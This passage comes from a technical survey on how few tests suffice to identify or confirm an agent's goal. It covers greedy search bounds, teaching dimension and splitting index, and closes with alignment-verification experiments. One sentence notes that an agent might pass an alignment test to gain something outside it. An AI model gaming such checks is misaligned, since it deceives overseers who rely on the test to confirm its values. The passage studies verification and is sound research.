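Guillory and Bilmes were the first to prove a guarantee that covers unequal costs, unequal priors and several responses together. Zhuo and Nagarajan give the ratio in that guarantee as 108 ln(N c_max/c_min), where N is the number of goals and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest cost of a test. The ratio is about 1,075 for 21 goals and costs from 1 to 1,000. Gupta, Nagarajan and Ravi later proved a ratio that doesn't depend on the costs, using a procedure that chooses a whole sequence of tests at each step. Zhuo and Nagarajan estimate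 that the constant in that guarantee and in two later ones is over 100. Their own guarantee is a factor of 32 for the same 21 goals, whatever the costs.

When a test has more than two responses, "most even" can mean several things. Li and colleagues list three: minimising the largest set of goals that could remain, separating the most pairs of goals, and gaining the most information. With two responses, all three select the same test.

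Suppose the tester in the free version can leave some types out of both rooms and must choose between two first tests for eight equally likely goals. The even split puts four types in each room. The uneven split puts five on the left and two on the right, and leaves one out. The even split leaves four goals to distinguish, while the uneven split can leave five. However, the uneven split separates 17 pairs of goals rather than 16, and yields 1.30 bits of information rather than 1. If any test is available afterwards, the uneven split is better, because it leads to an average of 2.25 tests in total rather than 2.5.

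### Equally likely goals

When goals are equally likely and each test has two possible responses, the count-based rule and generalized binary search always agree. Kosaraju and colleagues showed that in this case the greedy ratio is of order log N / log log N if the best tree has depth of order log N, and they conjectured that the same holds for every list. Li and colleagues proved the conjecture 20 years later by showing that the ratio is at most 6 log N / log Q*, a guarantee that improves as the best tree gets longer.

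The proof divides the tests in the greedy tree into those with balanced splits and those with unbalanced ones. The tree cannot contain too many balanced splits, because each yields a good deal of information. The proof handles the unbalanced splits using an earlier result about covering a set of items as early as possible on average, a problem in which greedy choice gives an average time at most four times the minimum.

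With a million goals and a best tree that averages 20 tests, the bound from Li and colleagues gives a ratio of 28, which is worse than the 14.8 from Adler and Heeringa. If the best tree averages 1,000 tests, the ratio falls to 12. The newer bound is therefore more useful for tables where even the best tester needs many tests, like the restricted version of the two-room example. For unequal priors, Li and colleagues add a term ln(p_max/p_min), where p_max is the largest prior probability and p_min the smallest.

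*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Set Cover* (Szyfelbein, 2026) evaluates tests in batches instead of one at a time. The tester looks for the batch that takes the least total effort to split the remaining goals into groups that each contain at most half of them. The best decision tree contains such a batch, made up of the tests on the path that follows the largest group, up to and including the first test where no response leaves more than half the goals. The chosen batch therefore takes no more effort than the best tree does in its worst case, and no more than twice what the tree takes on average.

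Finding the batch that requires the least testing is hard, so Szyfelbein accepts a batch that splits the goals into groups of at most 83% of the current number, then repeats the process on whichever group remains. The resulting tree has a worst case within a factor of 3.65 log₂ N of the best possible and an average within a factor of 7.3 log₂ N of the best possible. The average-case guarantee applies only to a uniform prior.

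### Which rule to use under a skewed prior

For up to about twenty goals, the tester should compute the best tree instead of relying on either rule. For longer lists, checking the smallest probabilities helps the tester choose a rule. If they are all well above 1/N², generalized binary search is a reasonable choice. If some are much smaller, it is safer to use the count-based rule or to raise those probabilities to 1/N² before using generalized binary search. A cautious tester can also simulate both rules on the response table before running any real test and use the one with the lower average number of tests. This takes little extra work because the table already contains every predicted response.

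A tester with a fixed limit on the number of tests can ignore the skew and give every goal the same weight. Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) note in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* that the greedy rule's worst case is also within a factor of order log(1/p_min) of the best possible, where the prior is used only in the proof. Equal weights maximise p_min, so the factor becomes of order log N.

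On very long lists, the tester may have to estimate the totals and accept a test that divides the goals almost as evenly as the best one. Gonen and colleagues prove that approximate greedy rules do not, in general, guarantee a ratio that depends on the true goal's own probability instead of p_min, so even a likely goal may not be quick to identify. They recover this guarantee by having the tester stop early, while several goals remain, and predict the agent's other responses by a majority vote of those goals. This suits a tester who wants to predict what the agent will do in the remaining situations and doesn't need to identify its goal. Neither rule, unchanged, suits a tester who needs only the goal's class, because both favour tests that separate goals within the same class.

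## When a logarithmic number of tests is guaranteed

A low approximation ratio does not guarantee a short search, because even the best procedure may need many tests. In the restricted version of the two-room example, generalized binary search is as good as any other procedure, so its ratio is exactly 1, but it still needs N − 1 tests for N types. The ratio alone therefore doesn't tell a tester with a thousand candidate goals whether to expect about ten tests or about a thousand, which would be more useful to know.

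Amin and Singh proved one guarantee for an observer who can build any environment and another for an observer limited to a fixed set. The first observer can ask the agent to choose between two states, and can do this for up to d/2 pairs in a single experiment, where d is the number of states. Each experiment halves the number of states that could have the highest reward, so about log₂ d experiments find it. The observer finds the lowest reward in the same way, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the highest and the lowest, which halves the uncertainty about all the rewards at once. With a fixed set of environments, the greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best n experiments are sure to rule out, where V is the volume of reward functions possible at the start. This guarantee is only relative, because the formula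 puts no limit on n.

### Coherence and neighbourliness

Nowak found two numbers, calculable from the response table, that together guarantee a logarithmic number of tests. The guarantee applies when each test has two possible responses and the agent never errs. The two responses are labelled +1 and −1.

The *coherence* c* measures how well a mixture of tests can balance every goal's responses. Suppose the tester picks tests at random, with probabilities P(x) of the tester's choosing. If goal h predicts the response h(x) to test x, its average response is Σ P(x)h(x), which is zero if the goal gives both responses equally often. The coherence is

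c* = min over P of max over h of |Σ P(x)h(x)|.

A lower c* is better. In the free version, the tester can run Test 1 half the time and swap the rooms' contents the other half. An agent with any of the goals then goes left half the time, so c* = 0. In the restricted version, the best mixture shows all eight types equally often. An agent with any of the goals enters one time in eight, for an average of −0.75, so c* = 0.75. With N types, c* = 1 − 2/N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

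The *neighbourliness* k is the smallest number for which the tester can get from any test to any other in steps that each change the agent's predicted response under at most k goals. In the free version, moving one type to the other room changes the predicted response under one goal, so k = 1. In the restricted version, replacing A with B changes it under two goals, so k = 2.

Nowak's theorem says that generalized binary search, counting all goals equally, needs at most

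log N / log(1/λ) tests, rounded up, where λ = max((1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)).

| Version | c* | k | λ | Nowak's bound | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, 8 types | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 6 | 3 |
| Free, 100 types | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 12 | 7 |
| Restricted, 8 types | 0.75 | 2 | 7/8 | 16 | 7 |
| Restricted, 100 types | 0.98 | 2 | 0.99 | 459 | 99 |

For the restricted version the bound grows roughly as N ln N, which is worse than the N − 1 tests that always suffice.

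### Why the two numbers limit the search

Suppose v goals remain. The balance of a test is the number of these goals whose predicted response is +1 minus the number whose predicted response is −1. Let c* ≤ c < 1. Under the best mixture of tests, each goal's average response lies between −c and c, so the average balance lies between −cv and cv.

If some test has a balance within those limits, its larger part contains at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the goals, so running the test removes at least a fraction (1 − c)/2 of them.

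If no test has a balance between −cv and cv, then some test must have a balance above cv and another a balance below −cv, because the average lies in between. A sequence of tests connects these two, with each step changing at most k goals. Each changed goal shifts the balance by 2, so no step shifts it by more than 2k. But one step must go from above cv to below −cv, a shift of more than 2cv. Hence v is less than k/c. Some test always removes at least one goal, which is then more than c/k of the set.

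Each test therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 or 1 − c/k of the goals, whichever is larger. Both fractions equal (k + 1)/(k + 2) when c = k/(k + 2). If c* is larger than k/(k + 2), the best available choice is c = c*, which gives (1 + c*)/2. If λ is the resulting fraction, at most Nλ^q goals remain after q tests, and the search ends once Nλ^q is 1 or less.

The free version does better than its bound because the 2/3 comes from sets of three goals, where the best test may remove only one. When c* = 0 and k = 1, the balance changes in steps of 2 and has to cross zero, so some test splits an even number of goals exactly in half and an odd number as evenly as possible. The worst-case number of tests therefore equals the lower bound from counting, log₂ N rounded up.

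### Checking a response table

Both numbers are easy to compute. To find k, the tester counts, for each pair of tests, the goals that predict different responses to the two tests. The tester then links pairs of tests, starting with the smallest counts, until all the tests are connected. The count for the last link added is k. Nowak describes an equivalent check that tries different values of k and takes powers of a matrix. Standard software can find c* by solving a linear programme.

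Any two of Tests 1 to 3 in the two-room example differ on four goals, so k = 4. Goal A predicts "left" on all three, so c* = 1 and λ = 1. The theorem therefore gives no bound, even though these three tests identify every goal.

The tester can fix this in the analysis by adding a copy of each column with the responses reversed. A reversed column divides the goals exactly as the original does, so the search doesn't change, but c* falls to 0. For Tests 1 to 3, k stays at 4 and the bound becomes 12 tests. In the restricted version, adding the reversed copies also lowers c* to 0, but it raises k from 2 to 6, because "show A" and the reverse of "show B" differ on every goal except A and B. λ is still 7/8. The theorem holds with or without the reversed copies, so the tester can use whichever bound is lower.

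A low c* does not by itself guarantee a logarithmic number of tests, as an example adapted from Mussmann and Liang (2018), *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, shows. Suppose an agent eats all but one of eight types, and the tester must find out which one it refuses. The tester puts any selection of the types in a room, and the agent enters if it finds something to eat. No candidate enters an empty room and every candidate enters a full one, so mixing those two tests gives c* = 0. But any room with two or more types attracts every candidate, and a room with a single type puts off only one, so the tester needs seven tests. The problem does show up in k, which is large because putting one type in the empty room changes the responses of seven candidates.

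If the table fits in a computer, simulating the greedy search gives a more accurate count than any bound. The theorem is more useful when the list is not yet final. Removing goals from the list can't raise c* or k, so a value of λ calculated for a long list also holds for every shorter list taken from it.

### Steps that change many goals

Nowak's condition fails on many tables where the greedy rule works well, because a small change to a test can alter the responses of a large share of the goals. Mussmann and Liang noticed that the greedy rule still works well if other tests can easily divide the goals whose responses changed.

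They call a problem *s-split-neighbourly* (writing s as 1/α) if the tester can get from any test to any other by permitted steps. A step is permitted if, for every group of two or more goals whose response changes from −1 to +1, some test in the table puts at least a fraction 1/s of the group on each side. Nowak's bound then holds with s in place of k. Any k-neighbourly table with k of at least 2 is also k-split-neighbourly, since some test always splits a group of two to k goals with at least one goal on each side.

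The proof starts like Nowak's. If every test is lopsided on the remaining set, some step must change the responses of most goals in the set at once. By assumption, another test divides the goals whose responses changed. Since these are most of the set, that test also divides the whole set reasonably well.

In the earlier example, identifying an agent that wants two of 1,000 types took about 667 tests on average when the tester showed one type at a time. Suppose instead that the tester can put any selection of types in a room, and the agent enters if the room contains either type it wants. Adding one type to an empty room changes the responses of all 999 candidates that include it, so k = 999 and Nowak's bound is over 13,000 tests. But filling a room with half of the other types divides those 999 candidates about evenly. Mussmann and Liang prove that a list of agents that each want at most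 m types is (m + 1)-split-neighbourly. With m = 2 and c* = 0, λ is 4/5, and 59 tests are enough for all 499,500 candidates.

For points on a circle, Mussmann and Liang keep only the lines that leave at least a quarter of the points on each side, which excludes the star that required 100 tests for 100 points. With that many points, this leaves 5,100 candidates, and c* is at most 0.5. Moving from one point to the next changes the responses of 102 candidates. Nowak allows a candidate and its opposite to be counted once, which makes k = 51, but the bound is still 449 tests. However, the candidates whose responses change in the same direction differ only in where their arc ends, so testing a point among those ends divides them. The list is 3-split-neighbourly, which gives a bound of 39 tests.

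Mussmann and Liang prove similar results for finding an object on a grid by asking whether it is near a given point, and for some classifiers with yes/no inputs. In all their examples k is at least √N/2. They had to do each proof by hand, because the condition covers every subset of the goals that change, which is far too many to check one by one. They also remark, anecdotally, that the known bad cases for the greedy rule tend to be contrived.

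### Changing the tests

When the checks fail and a simulation confirms that the search is slow, the tester can try to add tests that divide large groups of goals. Nowak gives an example with the same structure as the restricted version, in which each candidate responds only within its own interval and no two intervals overlap. Testing single points takes a number of tests proportional to N, but testing whether the response occurs anywhere in a chosen half, quarter or smaller block takes log₂ N tests, rounded up. In the restricted version, the tester would put four types in the room at once, then two, then one.

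Other additions help much less. If the tester puts one type in each room instead of leaving one room empty, each test can rule out two goals instead of one, and the worst case for eight types falls from seven tests to four. For N types, the worst case is still about N/2 tests.

The points available for testing matter as much as the kind of question. Suppose each of the 9,902 candidates on the circle is a specific, known line, and the tester may ask about any point in the plane. Crossing a line changes only that candidate's response (and its opposite's, if listed), and points spread over a very large disc fall about equally on both sides of every line. So k = 1 and c* = 0, and 14 tests are enough, instead of the 100 needed on the circle. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions d. But if the tester can use only points inside a cube, Nowak's bound grows to the order of 2^d log N,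 because each candidate might give a positive response at just one corner.

Another option is to have the agent compare two things. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) let the learner ask which of two points is further towards the positive side of the unknown line. The learner picks 30 points at random, asks which side each is on, and uses up to 30 comparisons to find the closest point to the line on each side. It can then work out the side of every point in two wedges, which at least half the time contain half of the points still unknown. Repeating this for a million points takes about 2,400 questions on average, while asking only about sides can take a million. For an agent, a comparison would be a maze with two objects, like the ones Brown and Young used.

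In three or more dimensions, comparisons can be useless. Kane and colleagues construct a star whose candidates all rank the points in the same order, so comparisons can't distinguish between them. They show that a logarithmic number of tests is still enough if no point lies too close to the boundary or if the coordinates are numbers with few digits. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) relies instead on mild assumptions about how the points are distributed.

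Sometimes a single layout can't distinguish two goals because the agent takes the same path for both. Research on goal recognition design measures this problem by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of moves an agent can make before its path reveals its goal. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict this number for a grid and used it to choose which cells to block or unblock. Their method also accepts a model of an agent that plans badly, which matters if the response table would otherwise assume perfect planning.

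A tester could in principle add tests until every split is available. Kane and colleagues warn against this. They cite experiments by Lang and Baum in which very rich sets of questions worked poorly, and note that the people answering have limits. An agent in a very strange layout may likewise do something that the response table doesn't predict for any goal.

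## Confirming a suspected goal: the teaching dimension

A tester may already suspect a particular goal. For example, someone who has trained an agent to want A may only need to check that it does. In the free version of the two-room example, finding an unknown goal takes three tests, but a single test can confirm A. The tester runs Test 4, which puts A alone on the left. If the agent goes left, it wants A. If it goes right, the tester learns only that the suspicion was wrong. The same method works for any other type.

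### Teaching sets

A *teaching set* for a goal is a set of tests that together distinguish it from every other goal on the list. If the agent responds to all of them as an agent with that goal would, no other listed goal fits. The *teaching dimension* of a list is the size of the smallest teaching set for the goal that is hardest to confirm. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) describes a teacher who knows the answer and chooses examples to convince a learner. The learner may believe any answer that fits the examples, so the teacher has to rule out all the others.

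In the restricted version with eight goals, the tester can confirm any goal by showing that type and watching the agent enter. The teaching dimension is therefore 1, although finding the goal can take seven tests. Adding a ninth candidate, "wants nothing", raises the teaching dimension to 8, because that candidate is the centre of a star, meaning that each test can rule out only one of the other eight. Those eight still take one test each to confirm, so the average over all nine is about 1.8.

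Goldman and Kearns proved that if a list of N goals has a teaching dimension of N − 1, the highest possible, then removing one particular goal lowers it to 1. Because a single goal can have such a large effect, some researchers prefer the average size of a teaching set. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) cites a proof that this average is at most on the order of √N. With 100 points on a circle, the all-negative candidate takes 100 tests to confirm, but most others take four, one at each end of the positive arc and one just outside each end. The average over all 9,902 candidates is almost exactly four.

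Confirming a suspected goal can take far fewer tests than finding it. Suppose objects come in 20 sizes and 20 shades, and an agent approaches an object only if its size and shade both fall within certain ranges. There are 44,100 possible pairs of ranges. Goldman and Kearns show that six tests are enough to confirm any of them: two objects at opposite corners of the accepted region, and one object just beyond each of its four sides. Finding the ranges takes at least 399 tests in the worst case, because the agent may accept only one of the 400 combinations of size and shade.

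Sometimes confirming a goal is no easier than finding it. If the tester in the free version has only Tests 1 to 3, confirming A takes all three, because B, C and E each differ from A on only one test, and that test is different for each goal.

To find a small teaching set, the tester lists the rivals each test would rule out, then looks for the fewest tests that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns point out that this is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The greedy method, which always adds the test that rules out the most remaining rivals, finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

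### How far the tester trusts the list

One test confirms A in the restricted version only because every listed agent wants exactly one type. An agent that wanted both A and H would also enter when shown A. A tester who had to allow for every combination of types would need all eight tests. Goschin proves more generally that the number of tests that confirm a goal within the list, plus the number needed to prove that the agent's responses match one of the listed goals, is at least the number of available tests. So when a goal takes fewer tests to confirm on a trusted list, it takes more to show that the list was right.

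Allowing for slightly more candidates can also greatly increase the number of tests needed for confirmation. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many examples it takes to certify that a trained network computes exactly the intended function. For circuits of simple threshold units with at least two layers, allowing one extra unit can make this number grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The problem remains even if a modest number of mistakes is allowed. Limiting only the proportion of mistakes can avoid it, but may leave exponentially many failures undetected.

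### Why finding takes at least as many tests

When a procedure correctly identifies an agent's goal as B, its tests must have ruled out every other goal. Otherwise, it would also return B for some agent with a different goal. The tests therefore form a teaching set for B. The same is true of every goal, so the worst-case number of tests is at least the teaching dimension. The average number of tests is at least the average size of each goal's smallest teaching set, weighted by the same prior.

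This lower bound is weak for the restricted version with eight goals, where it gives one test instead of seven. The smallest teaching set for H is a single test, but a tester who does not yet suspect H has no reason to run it first. The figure of seven came from comparing the goals with an imaginary row of "stays out" responses, which no listed goal matches. The lower bound improves if it also covers response patterns that match no listed goal.

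Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, did this with the *extended teaching dimension* (ETD). A pattern assigns a response to every available test, whether or not any listed goal predicts those responses. A *specifying set* for a pattern is a set of tests on which at most one listed goal agrees with it. Each pattern has a smallest specifying set, and the ETD is the size of the largest of these. For the eight-goal restricted version, the ETD is 7, and the pattern that needs 7 tests is that row of "stays out" responses.

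In the free version, the ETD is 2 whenever there are at least four types. The tester can put the types in order and consider the tests with the first type on the left, then the first two, and so on until only the last is on the right. If the pattern has the agent going left when only the first type is there, or right when only the last type is there, that one test leaves a single goal. Otherwise, the response must switch from right to left at some point in the sequence, and the tests just before and after the switch leave only the type that moved between them.

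### Upper and lower bounds from majority votes

For tests with two responses, Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives these bounds on the best possible worst case, crediting earlier work by Moshkov and Hegedüs:

max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ tests needed ≤ (ETD / log₂ ETD) log₂ N + ETD.

The lower bound holds for the same reason as before. If a procedure receives the hardest pattern of responses instead of the agent's real ones, it cannot stop until at most one goal fits the responses it has seen.

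The University of Washington's *lecture 17* gives a simpler upper bound, ETD × ⌈log₂ N⌉. Its proof uses an imaginary agent that always gives the response expected under most of the remaining goals. Some specifying set of at most ETD tests leaves at most one goal consistent with this agent's responses. The tester runs those tests on the real agent. If the real agent's responses all match the imaginary agent's, only one goal is left. If any response differs, that test rules out at least half of the remaining goals, and the tester repeats the process with the rest. Each round takes at most ETD tests, and the list can halve only about log₂ N times, which gives the bound.

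| Version | Teaching dimension | ETD | Lower bound | Tests needed | ETD × ⌈log₂ N⌉ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, 8 goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Free, 1,000 goals | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Restricted, 8 goals | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Restricted, 9 goals | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Bshouty's proof improves on this by having the tester run a single test whenever one divides the remaining goals reasonably well, and a whole batch only when none does. In that case, a large majority of the remaining goals predict the same response to each test, so a single response against the majority eliminates almost the whole list. This lowers the upper bound from 21 to 14 for the eight-goal restricted version and from 32 to 16 for the nine-goal one. Moshkov constructed lists for which no procedure can beat the improved bound by more than a constant factor. Either method is hard to use on a long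 list because finding the smallest specifying set is NP-hard.

*How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996), by Hellerstein and colleagues, also considers a tester with an informant. The tester may propose a goal, and the informant either accepts it or names a test on which the agent would respond differently. In the nine-goal restricted version, one proposal is enough, because any counterexample to "wants nothing" reveals the type the agent wants.

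The proof by Hellerstein and colleagues implies an upper bound of C log₂ N tests and proposals, rounded up, where C is the number of tests that suffice to show that an unlisted pattern matches no candidate. Here C is 2, because every unlisted pattern has the agent entering for at least two types, so the bound is 7. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) replaces log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension, roughly the number of wrong predictions that even the best guesser might make. The dimension is 1 here, so the bound falls to 2.

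Without an informant, the ordinary teaching dimension is still a good guide to the number of tests needed for some lists. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* credits Hellerstein and colleagues with proving this for "projection-closed" lists, where fixing one feature of the situation always turns a listed goal into another listed goal. Suppose each agent wants one combination of colour and shape. If the tester shows only red objects, an agent that wants a blue one behaves as if it wants nothing, so a projection-closed list must include "wants nothing". The teaching dimension then accounts for this pattern, which it missed when "wants nothing" was not on the list. Hegedüs's extended version removed the need for projection closure.

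### Nearly correct answers and noisy responses

*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a 2007 extension of these results to learners who need only a nearly correct answer. The extension uses a version of the ETD that can grow with the number of situations sampled. Hanneke and Yang show that the worst-case value of this measure equals the star number, and they also cite the 2007 work among methods that tolerate noisy responses.

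*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) adds that when the tester must choose from a fixed pool of situations, the error shrinks exponentially if and only if the tester can halve the remaining set of candidate goals with few tests. The paper conjectures that halving is still the key when the tester can invent new situations.

Finding a good answer can also be easier than confirming it. In the restricted version, a tester who guesses "wants nothing" may be right without running any tests, but needs eight to prove it. As a consequence, for a very broad range of problems, choosing tests actively eventually beats sampling them at random, as long as the learner does not have to know when its answer is good enough. Hanneke recounts this result, which Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan proved in 2010.

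### Checking an agent's rewards in two environments

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a short test, the same for every AI agent, that would show whether an agent shares a person's values, much as a driving test checks whether someone can drive. They represent those values by a reward function R. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. An agent is aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, its expected total discounted reward under R is at most ε below the best possible.

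They proved that two specially built environments are enough. The tester first rescales R so that the best state scores 1 and the worst 0. In every other state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. An agent that shares R is indifferent when α equals the score of its current state. The tester therefore sets α below each state's score by ε(1 − γ)/2 in one environment, where the agent should always stay, and above it by the same margin in the other, where the agent should always gamble.

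Suppose A is the best object, H is the worst, and B has a score of 0.6. If the margin is 0.05, an agent that has B should keep it when offered a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of H, but should accept the gamble when the chance of A is 65%. An agent that does both must value B between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale.

If every state passes, the agent's rescaled rewards are within ε(1 − γ)/2 of R everywhere. The discounted weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent misjudges the total value of any plan by at most ε/2. At worst, it overrates its own plan by ε/2 and underrates the best plan by ε/2, for a loss of ε. The guarantee covers every environment with the same states and rewards, including ones the tester has never built. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 limits the loss to 1 out of a possible 10.

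An agent can fail the test and still be aligned to within ε. If it values B at 0.67 and everything else correctly, it refuses the 65% gamble and fails. But a single error of 0.07 can cause a loss of at most 0.7, which is within the permitted loss of 1.

Amin and Singh's observer offers similar gambles but needs more experiments, because each one only halves the interval in which a state's reward could lie. A tester confirming R already knows where the interval should be and needs to check only its two ends.

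The figure of two also depends on what counts as a test. Brown and colleagues assume that the tester sees the agent's whole policy in each environment, meaning its choice in every state. With 1,000 states, the two environments contain 1,996 choices that matter, so a tester who has to place the agent in each state separately needs 1,996 trials.

### When the agent is not rational or the environment is fixed

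The theorem assumes a *rational* agent, one that takes only actions that maximise its own expected reward. This lets the tester draw conclusions about environments where nobody has watched the agent. Brown and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, a tester who sees only the agent's actions cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations. The tester then has to accept some probability of error. For example, an agent that errs at random one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks.

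Even a rational agent may pass by chance if its reward is the same in every state, and Amin and Singh's experiments could not rule out this case either. The proof does not cover such an agent because rescaling cannot make equal rewards run from 0 to 1. The theorem also does not cover an agent that passes to get something outside the test, since its rewards would depend on more than the states the tester controls.

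Many testers cannot offer an agent a gamble between the best and worst states. Brown and colleagues instead consider a single fixed environment and assume that R and the agent's reward function are both weighted sums of the same k known features. Wherever R makes one action better than another, this puts a condition on the agent's weights. An agent whose weights strictly satisfy all the conditions is exactly aligned in that environment. The tester can check this by asking for the agent's weights, for the rewards of at most k states, or for preferences between courses of action. The agent must be able to answer these questions and must answer truthfully.

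### Experiments with grids and simulated driving

The experiments used these questions, along with several action-based shortcuts, but not the two-environment test. In one grid, the agent had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent with the same features. One tested whether the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and the other tested whether it preferred ordinary squares to water.

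Brown and colleagues then generated 50 random grids for each combination of grid size and number of features. They drew 50 random reward functions and tested the best policy for each as an agent. Asking for the weights or for preferences produced no errors. Among the methods that used only actions, the one based on trajectories chosen to teach the reward function was almost always right. A less demanding method, asking about one state for each condition that the others did not already imply, passed more misaligned agents. Asking about every state where the choice of action matters a lot took the most questions, and the number grew with grid size even when the reward function was no more complex.

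In a driving simulator experiment, the test builder had no access to a simulated person's reward function. An algorithm asked the simulated person to choose between pairs of drives, then built a test from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of the answers, dropping redundant questions and those where the two drives were nearly equal in value. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. Using more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. A classification counted as correct if it agreed with the simulated person's answers to a much larger set of questions, so the result shows that a short questionnaire can give the same classifications as a long one.

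A pilot study with real preferences from the researchers themselves reached at most 72% accuracy. They judged whether each reward function was actually aligned by looking at one good drive for it, and they acknowledge that this could miss bad behaviour in situations a reasonable driver rarely gets into.

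## Settling for a nearly correct goal: splitting index and disagreement coefficient

A tester who only needs to predict an agent's behaviour in ordinary use can accept a slightly wrong goal. This tester often works from a *pool* of naturally arising situations, such as logged ones, and cannot build new ones. Dasgupta defines the *distance* between two goals as the fraction of these situations in which they predict different responses. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and looks for a goal within distance ε of the true one.

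Take the restricted version of the two-room example with 100 types and the extra candidate "wants nothing", and suppose each type turns up in 1% of situations. An agent that wants one type differs from an agent that wants nothing in 1% of situations, and from an agent that wants another type in 2%. At ε = 1%, the tester can name "wants nothing" without running any test. At ε = 0.9%, the tester needs 100 tests in the worst case. The distance weights all situations equally, so a goal that is wrong only in rare but dangerous situations can still count as nearly correct.

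Drawing tests at random from the pool works to some extent. A goal more than ε from the true one survives m random tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If the list has N goals, ln(N/δ)/ε random tests rule out all goals that far from the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million goals, a tolerance of 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 1,682 tests.

For infinite lists, the *VC dimension* d replaces ln N. It is the largest number of tests for which the candidate goals predict every possible combination of responses. In the free version, the eight types predict all eight combinations on Tests 1 to 3, so d = 3. In the restricted version, no agent enters for both A and B, so d = 1. Random testing needs on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε tests. Choosing the tests might reduce the factor 1/ε to log(1/ε).

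### Pairs that remain to be separated

Generalized binary search is poorly suited to this aim because it tries to halve the number of remaining goals regardless of how similar they are. If 990 of 1,000 goals all lie within ε of each other, tests that distinguish among those 990 are wasted. Tosh and Dasgupta (2017) argue in *Diameter-Based Active Learning* that the tester should instead reduce the *diameter* of the remaining set, which is the largest distance between any two goals in it. Once the diameter is at most ε, any remaining goal is close enough to the true one.

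But a useful test may leave the diameter unchanged, because it may rule out neither of the two most distant goals. Dasgupta therefore counts the pairs of remaining goals that are more than ε apart. A response removes a pair if it rules out at least one of the two goals. A test *ρ-splits* the pairs if every possible response removes at least a fraction ρ of them.

A set of goals is (ρ, ε, τ)-*splittable* if, for every finite collection of pairs from it, at least a fraction τ of natural situations ρ-split those pairs that are more than ε apart. Here ρ measures how effective a good test is, and τ measures how common good tests are. The *splitting index* is the value of ρ for a given ε and τ.

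The example with 100 types gives 100 pairs, each made up of "wants nothing" and one of the types. If the tester shows A and the agent stays out, that eliminates only one of the 100 pairs, so ρ is 1/100. In general, ρ can never be much lower than ε, because two goals more than ε apart disagree in more than a fraction ε of situations, and a random test therefore separates each such pair with probability above ε. From this Dasgupta deduces that every set of goals is (ε/2, ε, ε/2)-splittable.

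The splitting index gives both a lower and an upper bound. If a set of goals is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable, then a tester who wants accuracy ε for every goal in it, with confidence above 3/4, must inspect at least 1/τ situations or run at least 1/ρ tests. Take a collection of pairs of goals that is hard to split. If the tester inspects fewer than 1/τ situations, there is at least a one in four chance that none of them ρ-splits the collection. Every available test then has a possible response that removes less than a fraction ρ of the pairs, so after fewer than 1/ρ such responses, some pair more than ε apart remains.

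For the upper bound, Dasgupta's procedure halves the diameter in each round. The tester draws batches of situations and runs the situation in each batch that is sure to remove the most pairs of goals, until no pairs that matter in that round remain. N goals form fewer than N²/2 pairs, and each test leaves at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the remaining pairs, so a round takes at most about 2 ln(N)/ρ tests, and there are about log₂(1/ε) rounds. If the list is infinite, the tester first replaces it with a finite set of representatives, and the logarithm of their number is of order d log(1/ε). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total is of order d/ρ tests and 1/ε + d/(ρτ) situations.

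Tosh and Dasgupta consider this procedure intractable for all but the simplest classes because the set of representatives is so large. Their version samples some of the remaining goals according to a prior and uses the pool to compute the distances between them. For each situation, it adds up the distances between sampled goals that predict one response, does the same for the other response, and keeps the larger total. The tester then runs the situation for which that total is smallest. The guarantee is worse than Dasgupta's by a factor of about log(1/ε).

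Progress has to be measured by the total distance between the remaining goals rather than the average. Tosh and Dasgupta found lists of goals where many situations split every collection of pairs well, yet every test has a response that leaves the average distance almost unchanged.

### Thresholds and ranges

Suppose an agent approaches any object of at least a certain size, and the tester wants to know that threshold. The tester orders the pairs of candidate thresholds by their smaller member and shows an object slightly larger than the smaller member of the middle pair. If the agent stays away, its threshold is higher than the object's size, which rules out the smaller member of every pair in the lower half. If it approaches, its threshold is no higher than the object's size, which rules out the larger member of every pair in the upper half, because the two members of each pair are more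 than ε apart. Either response rules out a member of at least half the pairs, so ρ = 1/2. Any object works if its size is in the band just above the middle pair's smaller member that makes up a fraction ε of the pool, so τ = ε.

At ε = 1%, a random sample of 368 objects has a 95% chance of including one within 1% of the threshold on each side. Repeated halving locates the threshold among them with nine tests instead of 368.

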